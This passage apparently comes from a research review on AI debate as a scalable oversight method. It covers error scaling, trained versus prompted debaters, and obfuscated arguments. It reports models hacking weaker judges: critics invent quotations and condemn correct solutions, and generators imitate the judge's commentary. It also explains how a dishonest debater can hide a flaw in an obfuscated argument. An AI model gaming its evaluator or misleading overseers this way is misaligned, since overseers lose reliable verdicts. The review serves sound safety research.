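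The decline can be sudden. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a small model trained on Rubik's Cube puzzles of one rotation solved 33% of puzzles with two rotations and 31% of those with three. A straight line through these results predicts 29% at four rotations, but the model solved only 13%.

Supervision can transfer from easy tasks to hard ones better than training does. In *AdaPRA* (2026), one AI agent checks another's data-science work against a list of common mistakes. A list made from easy tasks raised performance by 6.5 percentage points on easy tasks and 6.3 points on hard ones, even though the hard tasks involved new kinds of data, such as images and audio. The checking agent also added items as it worked on 79% of hard tasks and 51% of easy ones, so the original list may not account for the whole gain.

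Most of these studies test training on easy data. None measures debate error, since none has a debater argue for a wrong answer before a judge. They give some reason to think that a judge trained on easy questions would remain useful on somewhat harder ones, but they can't show how often a capable debater would mislead it.

### Debate results by difficulty

There is little direct evidence. Kenton and colleagues reported results for each task, but their tasks differ in subject as well as difficulty. Elasky and colleagues compared programming questions with harder puzzles but didn't divide either set by difficulty.

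Their results do show that a judge can benefit from debate on problems it can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve few of the puzzles alone, while Qwen3-4B did not benefit even though it could solve about half of the programming tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their online summary, says that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability threshold. The results for these two judges show that the threshold can't simply be a minimum solve rate on the task.

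Harder questions can also leave the judge with no correct answer to choose, because both debaters are more likely to be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates in which both sides produced their own answers to programming and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong. If each debater is right with probability p, independently of the other, both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², which is 1% when p is 0.9 and 64% when p is 0.2. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true probability would usually be higher. A judge who almost never sees two wrong answers on easy questions could therefore see them in most debates on hard ones.

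### When a debate is too short for the question

Error can also jump at a particular difficulty even if the debaters and judge stay the same. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and the correct answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on K of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one fact. The debaters can't lie, because the judge could check a fact and penalise a false claim, but they choose which facts to reveal. At the end, the judge works out the expected answer from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer wins.

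If K is at most N, the honest debater can reveal every relevant fact alone, so the judge reaches the right answer whatever the opponent does. If K is N + 1, the honest debater runs out of turns before revealing them all, and the opponent can use its turns to reveal irrelevant facts.

Take a debate of five rounds in which each fact is initially as likely to be true as false. One question asks whether all K facts are true, in a world where they are. The judge gives each unrevealed fact a 50% chance, so with K − 5 facts missing, it puts the probability of "yes" at 1/2^(K − 5). Another question asks whether the number of true facts is odd. A single missing fact could tip the answer either way, so the judge stays at 50% until it has seen them all. The table gives the distance between the judge's belief and the truth:

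| Facts the answer depends on | "Are they all true?" | "Is the number of true facts odd?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A study of questions with one to five facts would find no errors, and any curve fitted to its results would predict no errors on questions with six facts.

A dishonest debater can make the jump come at a lower difficulty by stalling. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where one fact makes the correct answer seem wrong until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal another fact that resolves the problem. Two such distractions leave the honest debater with only three of its five turns, so the jump comes at four facts instead of six. If more capable debaters find more distractions, the difficulty at which debate fails will depend on their capability. The smooth term k·g·d would describe this interaction between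 gap and difficulty badly.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if a debate's result depends heavily on who speaks last, it is probably far from the truth. But a large error doesn't always show up this way. For both questions in the table, the order makes no difference, even when the error is 0.5 or more.

Not every question behaves this way. When facts are independent pieces of evidence, as they roughly are in choosing a car, each one shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge's remaining error in log-odds is at most

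s × (K − 2N)

where s is the strength of the stronger of the two debaters' final arguments. With 30 facts, ten rounds and s = 0.1, the error is at most 1. A judge who ends at 80% should then believe something between 60% and 92%. This bound shrinks gradually as the debate gets longer, so extrapolation is much safer. A long proof or a large program is more like the question of whether all the facts are true, since one bad step can ruin it.

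The model also suggests why benchmarks might miss the jump. A critic needs only one failing input to show that a program is wrong. This may partly explain why Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, and it makes programming tasks a poor proxy for questions where the honest side must establish many facts.

Some evidence suggests that weaker judges need longer debates. The weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* could not reason step by step, and its verdicts held up better with each added turn of debate, up to three. The ordinary judge gained nothing from the third turn. Weaker judges may need more turns because they can work out fewer facts for themselves and need the debaters to supply more of them.

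Debaters in feature debate cannot make claims about many facts at once, as real debaters can. Kovařík and Carey consider allowing such claims an especially promising extension. As in the prime-counting example, a debater could state whether the number of true facts in each half of the list is odd, and repeated halving would reduce 1,000 facts to one in about ten exchanges. This moves the jump to far harder questions only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong, which neither debater can do in an obfuscated argument.

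## Do results from prompted debaters hold for debaters trained to win?

Most of the error rates so far come from prompted debaters, which are models instructed to debate but not trained on who won. The original proposal was to train debaters on the verdicts. Forecasting the error of trained debaters from results with prompted ones therefore means extrapolating over the amount of training t, as well as over difficulty d and the capability gap g. Most studies have measured the error e(d, g, t) only at t = 0.

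Training can change the error even when the questions stay the same and the debaters get no better at solving them. A prompted debater argues as it normally would. During training, a model tries many arguments, and the winning ones become more likely, whatever made them win. Suppose a prompted debater defending a wrong answer uses a misleading tactic once in 1,000 debates, and the judge falls for it 80% of the time. The tactic would probably never appear in a study of 500 such debates. If training raises its use to 90% and the judge falls for it just as often, the tactic alone will make the judge wrong in 72% of those debates. But the honest debater also trains and may learn to expose the tactic, so results from prompted debaters don't show whether the error will rise or fall.

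### Self-play on hidden stories

Anthropic (2023) tried self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself, but found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find such a gain, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the reading task with hidden stories. The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier story debates.

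At each turn in training, the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's side. Training then made the speech that led to higher confidence more likely, without using the answer key.

The trained debater beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 270 points, so the judge's error fell by roughly 1.5 percentage points for every 100 Elo points the debater gained. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of their answers that the judge accepted from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

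The trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before training, which fits the earlier finding that better debaters help mainly by quoting more of the story. Their skills also carried over to another judge, so they had apparently learned more than the quirks of the original one. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the debates, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

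This is good evidence that training can continue the trend from prompted debaters, but the conditions were favourable. The debaters had the story but were otherwise much less capable than the judge. Rebuttal also made little difference. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions where the honest side must refute a bad argument to win. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find strategies that confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments.

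### Choosing the best of many samples

Training is expensive, so researchers often approximate it with best-of-N sampling, as both 2024 studies did. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment built a more thorough version for debates in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic attacks it. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500. A weaker judge then scored the debates.

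With this pool, the researchers could calculate what would happen if either side picked its best argument from n attempts. The chance of picking the solution that ranks r-th from the bottom among N is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The solution that the judge likes best out of 50 has a 2% chance of turning up in one attempt, 18% in ten and 33% in twenty. The critic picks in the same way, choosing the critique that most lowers the judge's opinion of the solution.

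When there was no critic, picking the programming solutions that the judge preferred raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Adding a critic largely prevented this, even when the researchers didn't select among its critiques. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference on average. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and abstract puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

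The main results cover only 28 problems, and the average combines opposite effects. On five of the ten programming problems, selecting critiques helped because the more effective ones contained a working counterexample. On another programming problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selection made the outcome worse. This suggests that selecting for critiques that win can favour true objections when the critic can find them, but merely persuasive ones when it can't. An average from problems where the critic can find true objections would therefore poorly predict results on harder problems.

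Best-of-N sampling also can't reproduce everything training does. An argument that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts will almost never appear among 50 samples, but it may appear several times over a long training run and become more common with each win. Sampling also treats each problem separately, whereas a trained model can learn a tactic on one problem and use it on all of them. Arcadia Alignment says its method would miss such universal tricks.

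### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment closer to debate's intended use. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts serve as the reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. As the generator, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, which stayed fixed during training, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It decided whether the final answer was correct.

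The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training without a critic, and also with an answer key in place of the judge:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
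| Answer key | 77.3% | Stayed near the peak |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy that training lost by relying on the judge. The gain at the peak is small and comes from four runs with debate and three without. The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably keep training.

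To see whether the generator was hacking the judge, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. For example, suppose 65 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The generator wins 69% of the time, the judge's error is 17% and the MCC is 0.62. Later in training, 70 solutions are right, but the judge accepts 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The generator now wins 93% of the time, while the error has risen to 25% and the MCC has fallen to 0.32.

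Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. The generator learned to imitate the judge's commentary, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and this behaviour didn't develop. But when the researchers matched generators and critics from different stages of training, neither role was clearly improving after about 40% of the run. The MCC may have stayed stable after that partly because the debaters had stopped finding better strategies.

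The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems, and the generator at its peak solved 8 percentage points more. That is a narrow gap for predicting how debate would work with debaters far more capable than any judge.

### What happens to the instructions

The same experiment gives the most direct evidence of how prompted and trained debaters differ. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. Early in training, the first group often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end they rarely did, and both groups argued in the same way, because a critic received a higher reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

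Training also taught generators to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and they reached similar peak accuracy to the others. But when the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them. Instructions evidently lose their influence when they conflict with the reward. An accurate measurement of a prompted critic's behavior can therefore stop being relevant after enough training.

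As described earlier, an extra rebuttal made up for much of the accuracy lost by weakening the judge, but the debates disappointed the researchers. Critics invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Generators replied in capital letters and made accusations of their own. The judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal, so the format helped even though the arguments had become less honest.

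In preliminary runs, replacing the critic with a fixed, untrained model worked no better than having no critic. This seems to contradict the best-of-N results, in which an ordinary critic was enough. One likely reason is that a generator choosing among 50 solutions has little chance to learn what the critic misses, while a generator in training is trained against the same critic thousands of times. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer who relied on the best-of-N result might decide not to train the critic, whereas the DeepMind researchers concluded that training both sides together is essential.

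Their tests with less training data help explain why sampling one problem at a time could mislead. When a model trained on the answer key with only a fifth of the problems, it did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

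### Critics that win against right answers

All of the main debate runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This is why the researchers expect judge hacking by default. The limit worked, but it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake in full. That problem would probably get worse on harder questions, so success with a 150-word limit doesn't show that the same limit would work there.

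Around the same time, another team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on an easier set of competition problems, again with a weaker judge, and the critic learned to hack the judge. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn them harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

It may seem odd that solutions improved while the verdicts got worse. The explanation is that training depends on which solutions do better than others. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The debate error rate is

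0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.72

yet a right solution is still ten times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point, that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. A high debate error rate therefore need not prevent good training, but it would make the verdicts useless for deciding which individual answers to trust.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly, and the team had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The Gemini model still had a lot to learn in both roles. This explanation is plausible because an honest critic can win only when the solution is wrong. It can honestly win just 5% of debates if 95% of solutions are right, compared with 30% if 70% are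 right, and every further win requires misleading the judge.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini critic also hacked the judge on the harder problems when its output had no length limit. The two experiments also differed in their models, judges and training methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Anyone forecasting results for a new setup would have to guess which of these differences matter.

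The kind of error changed too. The prompted critics that Elasky and colleagues tested made most of their mistakes by approving wrong solutions, whereas the Qwen critic caused correct solutions to be rejected. A developer who prepared only for the errors seen with prompted critics would not be prepared for this one.

### Which objective limits mistakes?

In both training experiments, the critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, use a mathematical model to study what debaters should aim for. In each of T rounds, a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, and a responder argues against it. Neither knows in advance which arguments the judge will accept, so both must learn this from the verdicts.

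Call a round irrefutable if the answer is right and the proposer's arguments would win whatever the responder said. Let U be the number of irrefutable rounds, and let L_P and L_R be the numbers of rounds that the proposer and responder lose. Somebody loses every round, so T = L_P + L_R. The answer is never wrong in an irrefutable round, so the number of wrong answers M satisfies

M ≤ T − U = L_P + (L_R − U)

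The quantity in brackets is the responder's regret, the number of losses it could have avoided. There will be few wrong answers if the proposer rarely loses and the responder rarely loses a round it could have won.

Asking each debater to minimise its worst-case losses does not give this protection. In the worst case, the responder faces an irrefutable argument every time and loses all T rounds, so every strategy, including never challenging anything, is equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which the proposer starts by giving a wrong answer with a weak argument a quarter of the time. If the responder always gives in, the proposer can continue doing this, so the expected number of wrong answers is at least T/4, although the proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average. If the responder minimises regret, the expected number of wrong answers is at most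 1.5.

Ordinary training would probably not produce a critic that always gives in, because attacking would win more often. The result is more useful as a warning about measurement, since a generator that seldom loses may be right or may be facing a critic that misses chances to win.

The bound also assumes that nobody can defeat an irrefutable argument, an assumption that fails when a critic persuades a judge to reject a sound solution. Lechner and colleagues examine wrong verdicts separately, for debaters that cooperate to learn the right answers. They construct problems on which such debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to k × d if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can approach the share of wrong labels. A judge that errs 1% of the time in training might therefore produce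 a model that errs considerably more often. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how large the effect would typically be, but it means that a developer can't assume the trained model's error rate will match the judge's.

### What can measurements before training forecast?

Tests of the judge alone are a weak guide. Wang's finding that a judge's discernment before training was related to the depth of hacking gives them some value, but which weaknesses a model exploits also depends on what it tends to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested this by training a small model on mathematics problems against several judges, without debate. For each known weakness in a judge, they calculated its exposure:

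exposure = responses per training step × chance that the model writes such a response × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a weakness that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model triggers only once in 1,000 responses has an exposure of 0.23. One that the judge accepts only 40% of the time but the model triggers in 3% of responses has an exposure of 3.1, so the model should exploit it first. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a weakness, it started with the one with the highest exposure. Ranking weaknesses by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have picked out the first one in only six of those runs.

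This is encouraging for forecasts of how hacking begins, but the original model almost never wrote these responses, so the researchers deliberately made them more common before training. They also had to know the weaknesses in advance. Exposure did not predict later changes. Once the model was exploiting one weakness, it sometimes switched to another that the judge accepted more often.

Exploitation also depended on difficulty, occurring in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. The judge accepted most responses to easy problems, so a trick gained little over an ordinary solution. On hard problems, each successful trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on the model. A developer who tested training only on easy problems would see no hacking and might wrongly expect none on hard ones.

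Measuring debate error at several points during training is safer than measuring it once beforehand, but an early trend can still mislead. In the Qwen experiment with the weaker judge, the verdicts got much worse only after about 50 training steps, so a curve fitted to the first 50 would have missed this. Results from prompted debaters can reveal existing weaknesses and suggest which way training will first push the model, but they can't bound the error after a long search for winning arguments.

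The failures in these experiments were also mostly judge hacking, such as invented quotations and groundless attacks, where the judge fails to recognise a fault that could be found. A better judge or a rebuttal may help with these, but neither is likely to help with an obfuscated argument, because the opponent has no specific flaw to show the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats obfuscated arguments as a problem to solve through the rules of the debate, and proposes a protocol with mathematical guarantees for problems whose answers are sufficiently stable.

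None of the training experiments tried to count obfuscated arguments. They scored verdicts against known answers, which shows when the judge was wrong but not whether the losing debater could have found the flaw in its opponent's argument. Testing that would require giving the honest debater more time to search for the flaw in the debates it lost. Without such a test, a low error rate after training may mean that debate can handle obfuscated arguments, or only that the debaters had not yet produced any.

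## Why might obfuscated arguments appear only past a threshold?

The clearest examples of obfuscated arguments still come from people, not AI systems. Barnes and Christiano ran physics debates about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers alone.

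Dishonest debaters first used simpler tricks than obfuscated arguments, and the researchers changed the rules to stop these tricks. Some debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the new rules made both sides list specific claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim at a time. Others made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. One new rule required a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement to answer questions about it. But the researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

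### How a debater hides a flaw it can't find

The dishonest debater builds an obfuscated argument by looking for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each claim in the same way. The debater never learns which claim is false, so a rival with the same knowledge is unlikely to know either.

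Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F. It picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

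The honest debater can truthfully tell the judge that one of the 1,024 claims is false. But the claim the judge inspects will almost certainly be true, just as in a sound argument. The honest debater might say that the argument looks suspicious, since an expert may feel it is a strange way to approach the problem. But if that feeling comes from having solved many similar problems, there may be no way to justify it to a layperson.

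Honest arguments were often long, which makes the problem harder. Barnes and Christiano show two that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. In the expanded parts, the largest gap between the two sides' estimates was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

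"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" concludes that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the honest debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if there were many flaws. It suggests that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

This is good evidence that obfuscated arguments are possible, but weak evidence of how often they would win. The researchers could construct one for every physics question they were studying, but they published no error rate and had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tactics available.

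### A false claim whose flaw is out of reach

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) describes a case in which finding the flaw would require solving a famously hard problem. Alice claims that a very large number x is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

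Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of x. At most two of these claims are false. To identify the false ones, Bob would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and if he could keep narrowing that down, he would factor x. There is no publicly known way to do this quickly for large numbers, and RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible.

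This debate has the same form as the prime-counting example, but Bob no longer has unlimited computing power. He can know that Alice is wrong and still be unable to choose an interval.

Barnes and Christiano, who had used a similar example, doubted that this one would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so Bob's failure to find a factor means little. The physics arguments had no similar feature that the honest debater could point out.

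Factoring also differs from most tasks in that partial effort achieves nothing. Someone looking for the best route across a city finds better ones the longer they search, so if Alice presents a poor route, Bob can usually beat her by searching a little longer. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one of the researchers pointed out that factoring has a very wide gap between finding nothing and finding a factor. Debate is more likely to fail suddenly on questions with such a gap.

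### Three ways for ability to become error

As debaters steadily improve, errors from obfuscated arguments could appear only late, because building such an argument requires a minimum level of skill. The debater has to invent plausible subclaims, estimate how likely they are and keep them consistent. One absurd step gives the opponent something to attack. If an argument needs 50 plausible steps and the debater gets each one right 90% of the time, only about 0.5% of attempts will succeed. At 99% per step, about 60% will.

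Lack of skill may explain why the older and smaller models in debate studies didn't make obfuscated arguments. It explains less convincingly why the best models of late 2026 wouldn't, because people could build such arguments about physics in 2020, and Chandra and colleagues have since found that GPT-6 Astra does physics calculations at expert level.

Error could also rise because arguments become too long to check. If the honest debater has time to check 20 of an argument's n steps, and one step is wrong, the chance of finding it is 20/n. That is 100% for 20 steps, 20% for 100 steps and 2% for 1,000 steps. Now suppose that half of all arguments are sound, the other half contain one flaw, and the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw. The error rate is

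½ × (1 − 20/n)

which is zero at 20 steps, 40% at 100 and 49% at 1,000. The rise begins at a definite point, but a study that went slightly past that point would notice it, since the error is already 10% at 25 steps. In the feature debates that Kovařík and Carey analysed, by contrast, a single fact too many could take the judge from certainty to a coin toss.

Robust arguments are much easier to check. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is wrong only when at least 50 steps are wrong, checking 20 random steps finds a flaw in a bad argument at least 65% of the time.

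The remaining possibility is that debaters change strategy when obfuscation starts to pay. This could leave the measured error completely flat and then make it rise steeply. As an illustration, suppose a dishonest debater wins 15% of the time with ordinary false arguments, however capable it is. With an obfuscated argument, a debater of capability c wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(c − 600)/100))

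and it uses whichever kind of argument wins more often. When the two sides argue for opposing answers and one of them is right, the dishonest debater's win rate is the debate error rate:

| Capability c | Wins with ordinary arguments | Wins with obfuscated arguments | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| 400 | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| 427 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 500 | 15% | 27% | 27% |
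| 600 | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 15% | 88% | 88% |

The debater's skill at obfuscation improves smoothly throughout, but its choice of arguments changes at 427. A researcher who measured the error at 100, 200, 300 and 400 would find it flat at 15%, and would get the same results if obfuscation became useful only at 2,000, or never.

The example assumes that the debater switches to obfuscation as soon as it becomes the better strategy. A real debater has to discover that strategy first, and might do so late. If it first tried obfuscation at a capability of 700, the error would jump from 15% to 73%. The error rates above 50% also assume that the judge keeps trusting arguments that are usually wrong. A developer would need ground truth to notice that they are usually wrong.

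### Reasons to doubt a sudden rise

Honest debaters become more capable too. One that could check 200 steps instead of 20 would find the flaw in a 1,000-step argument 20% of the time instead of 2%. But this may not be enough, because in the logic example each new layer doubles the number of claims, so three or four more layers cancel out a tenfold increase in checking. And if the debate follows only one branch, the dishonest debater never has to write out the other branches.

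A better sense of where flaws are likely to be would help far more. In an argument with ten layers, an honest debater who guessed which half contained the flaw at each layer would find it in 0.1% of debates, while one who chose correctly 90% of the time at each layer would find it in 35%. So the honest debater's success depends on whether knowing the subject helps locate the flaw, and in the factoring example it doesn't help at all.

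Elasky and colleagues' results give only limited support to the optimistic side. The critics they tested helped by raising specific objections that the judge could check, but an honest debater has no such objection to raise against an obfuscated argument.

Obfuscation might also work on only a few kinds of question. The dishonest debater has to spread its uncertainty so thinly over many claims that none looks suspicious. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that this happens to be easy with prime factors but may often be hard, in ways that researchers could identify in advance. For many subjects, it may be hard to construct a long lie that doesn't soon contradict itself. This is plausible, but the physics debates count against it because the researchers could obfuscate every question they had been studying.

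The rules of debate could also remove the advantage. For example, Alice could write out her entire argument in steps that a person can follow. Bob then points to a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater can then win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem. But if a model reasons in 1,000 steps and each needs another 1,000 to explain to a person, Alice has to write a million steps. For conclusions that a model draws from patterns in its training data, a full explanation could be as long as the data.

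Another option is to let Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in some interval. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob can reveal the factor. But the copy could reply that it doesn't know. The judge could count this against Alice only if Bob's problem were about as hard as the original, and the researchers had no general way to establish that. For some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, Bob would also find it hard to create any problem whose answer he already knows.

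### Winning without finding the flaw

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues outlined depends on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they call the main way debate could fail to give the same result as a complete examination of the argument. They want the safety case to include a mathematical proof that whatever protocol the developer uses avoids this failure. They were optimistic about prover-estimator debate, a protocol that appeared a month later, in June 2025.

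In the current version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction. The number of points depends on the size of his error.

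Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be true. If Alice picks one at random and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so obfuscation earns her nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

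A dishonest Bob could cast the same doubt on a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that each is 90% likely and that one of them must be false. Alice gains only 0.1 by challenging him, and with 1,000 subclaims she would gain only 0.001. To prevent this, an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on every detail.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, even if the mistakes are related. Their example is the claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds do. The majority disappears only if a sixth of all studies are wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the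 conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all of its 1,000 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 1,000.

The protocol multiplies the points at stake by ρ in each round, so that catching Bob in a late round outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can come out ahead whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining points on average by lying, even when her argument is unstable. However, Alice can also lose with a correct but unstable argument. The protocol is therefore meant to replace one kind of error, accepting wrong answers, with another, rejecting right answers.

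Strict conditions limit the guarantee in practice. One of the theorems shows that Alice will be right more than 95% of the time at equilibrium, when neither side can do noticeably better by changing strategy. But for an argument with ρ = 4 and a depth of five, the stability and knowledge conditions can each fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. Training might succeed under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The limit on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so the factor grows from 64 with two subclaims to about a billion with ten.

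The main theorem in an earlier version also contained an error caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 revision fixed the error with a new definition.

### Checking how delicate an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, simplifies the protocol and gives a stronger guarantee. Alice now says which of her subclaims are true and which are false. If Bob shows that small errors in the subclaims could too easily overturn her conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that one.

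Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of picking an error, even if he knows nothing about the subject. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol can reject her argument as too sensitive.

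The measure of sensitivity is equivalent to ρ in prover-estimator debate. If Alice gives a wrong answer and the debate goes through L levels of subclaims, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^L. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is at least 1 in 1,024, so repeating the debate about 3,070 times would catch her with at least 95% probability. By contrast, if each claim rests on 99 papers, checking everything would mean examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom level.

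This result holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Each side's best strategy is also to be honest whatever the other does, which should make training easier. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it can only ask the judge questions and can't examine how the judge reaches an answer.

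### Does the question matter more than the gap?

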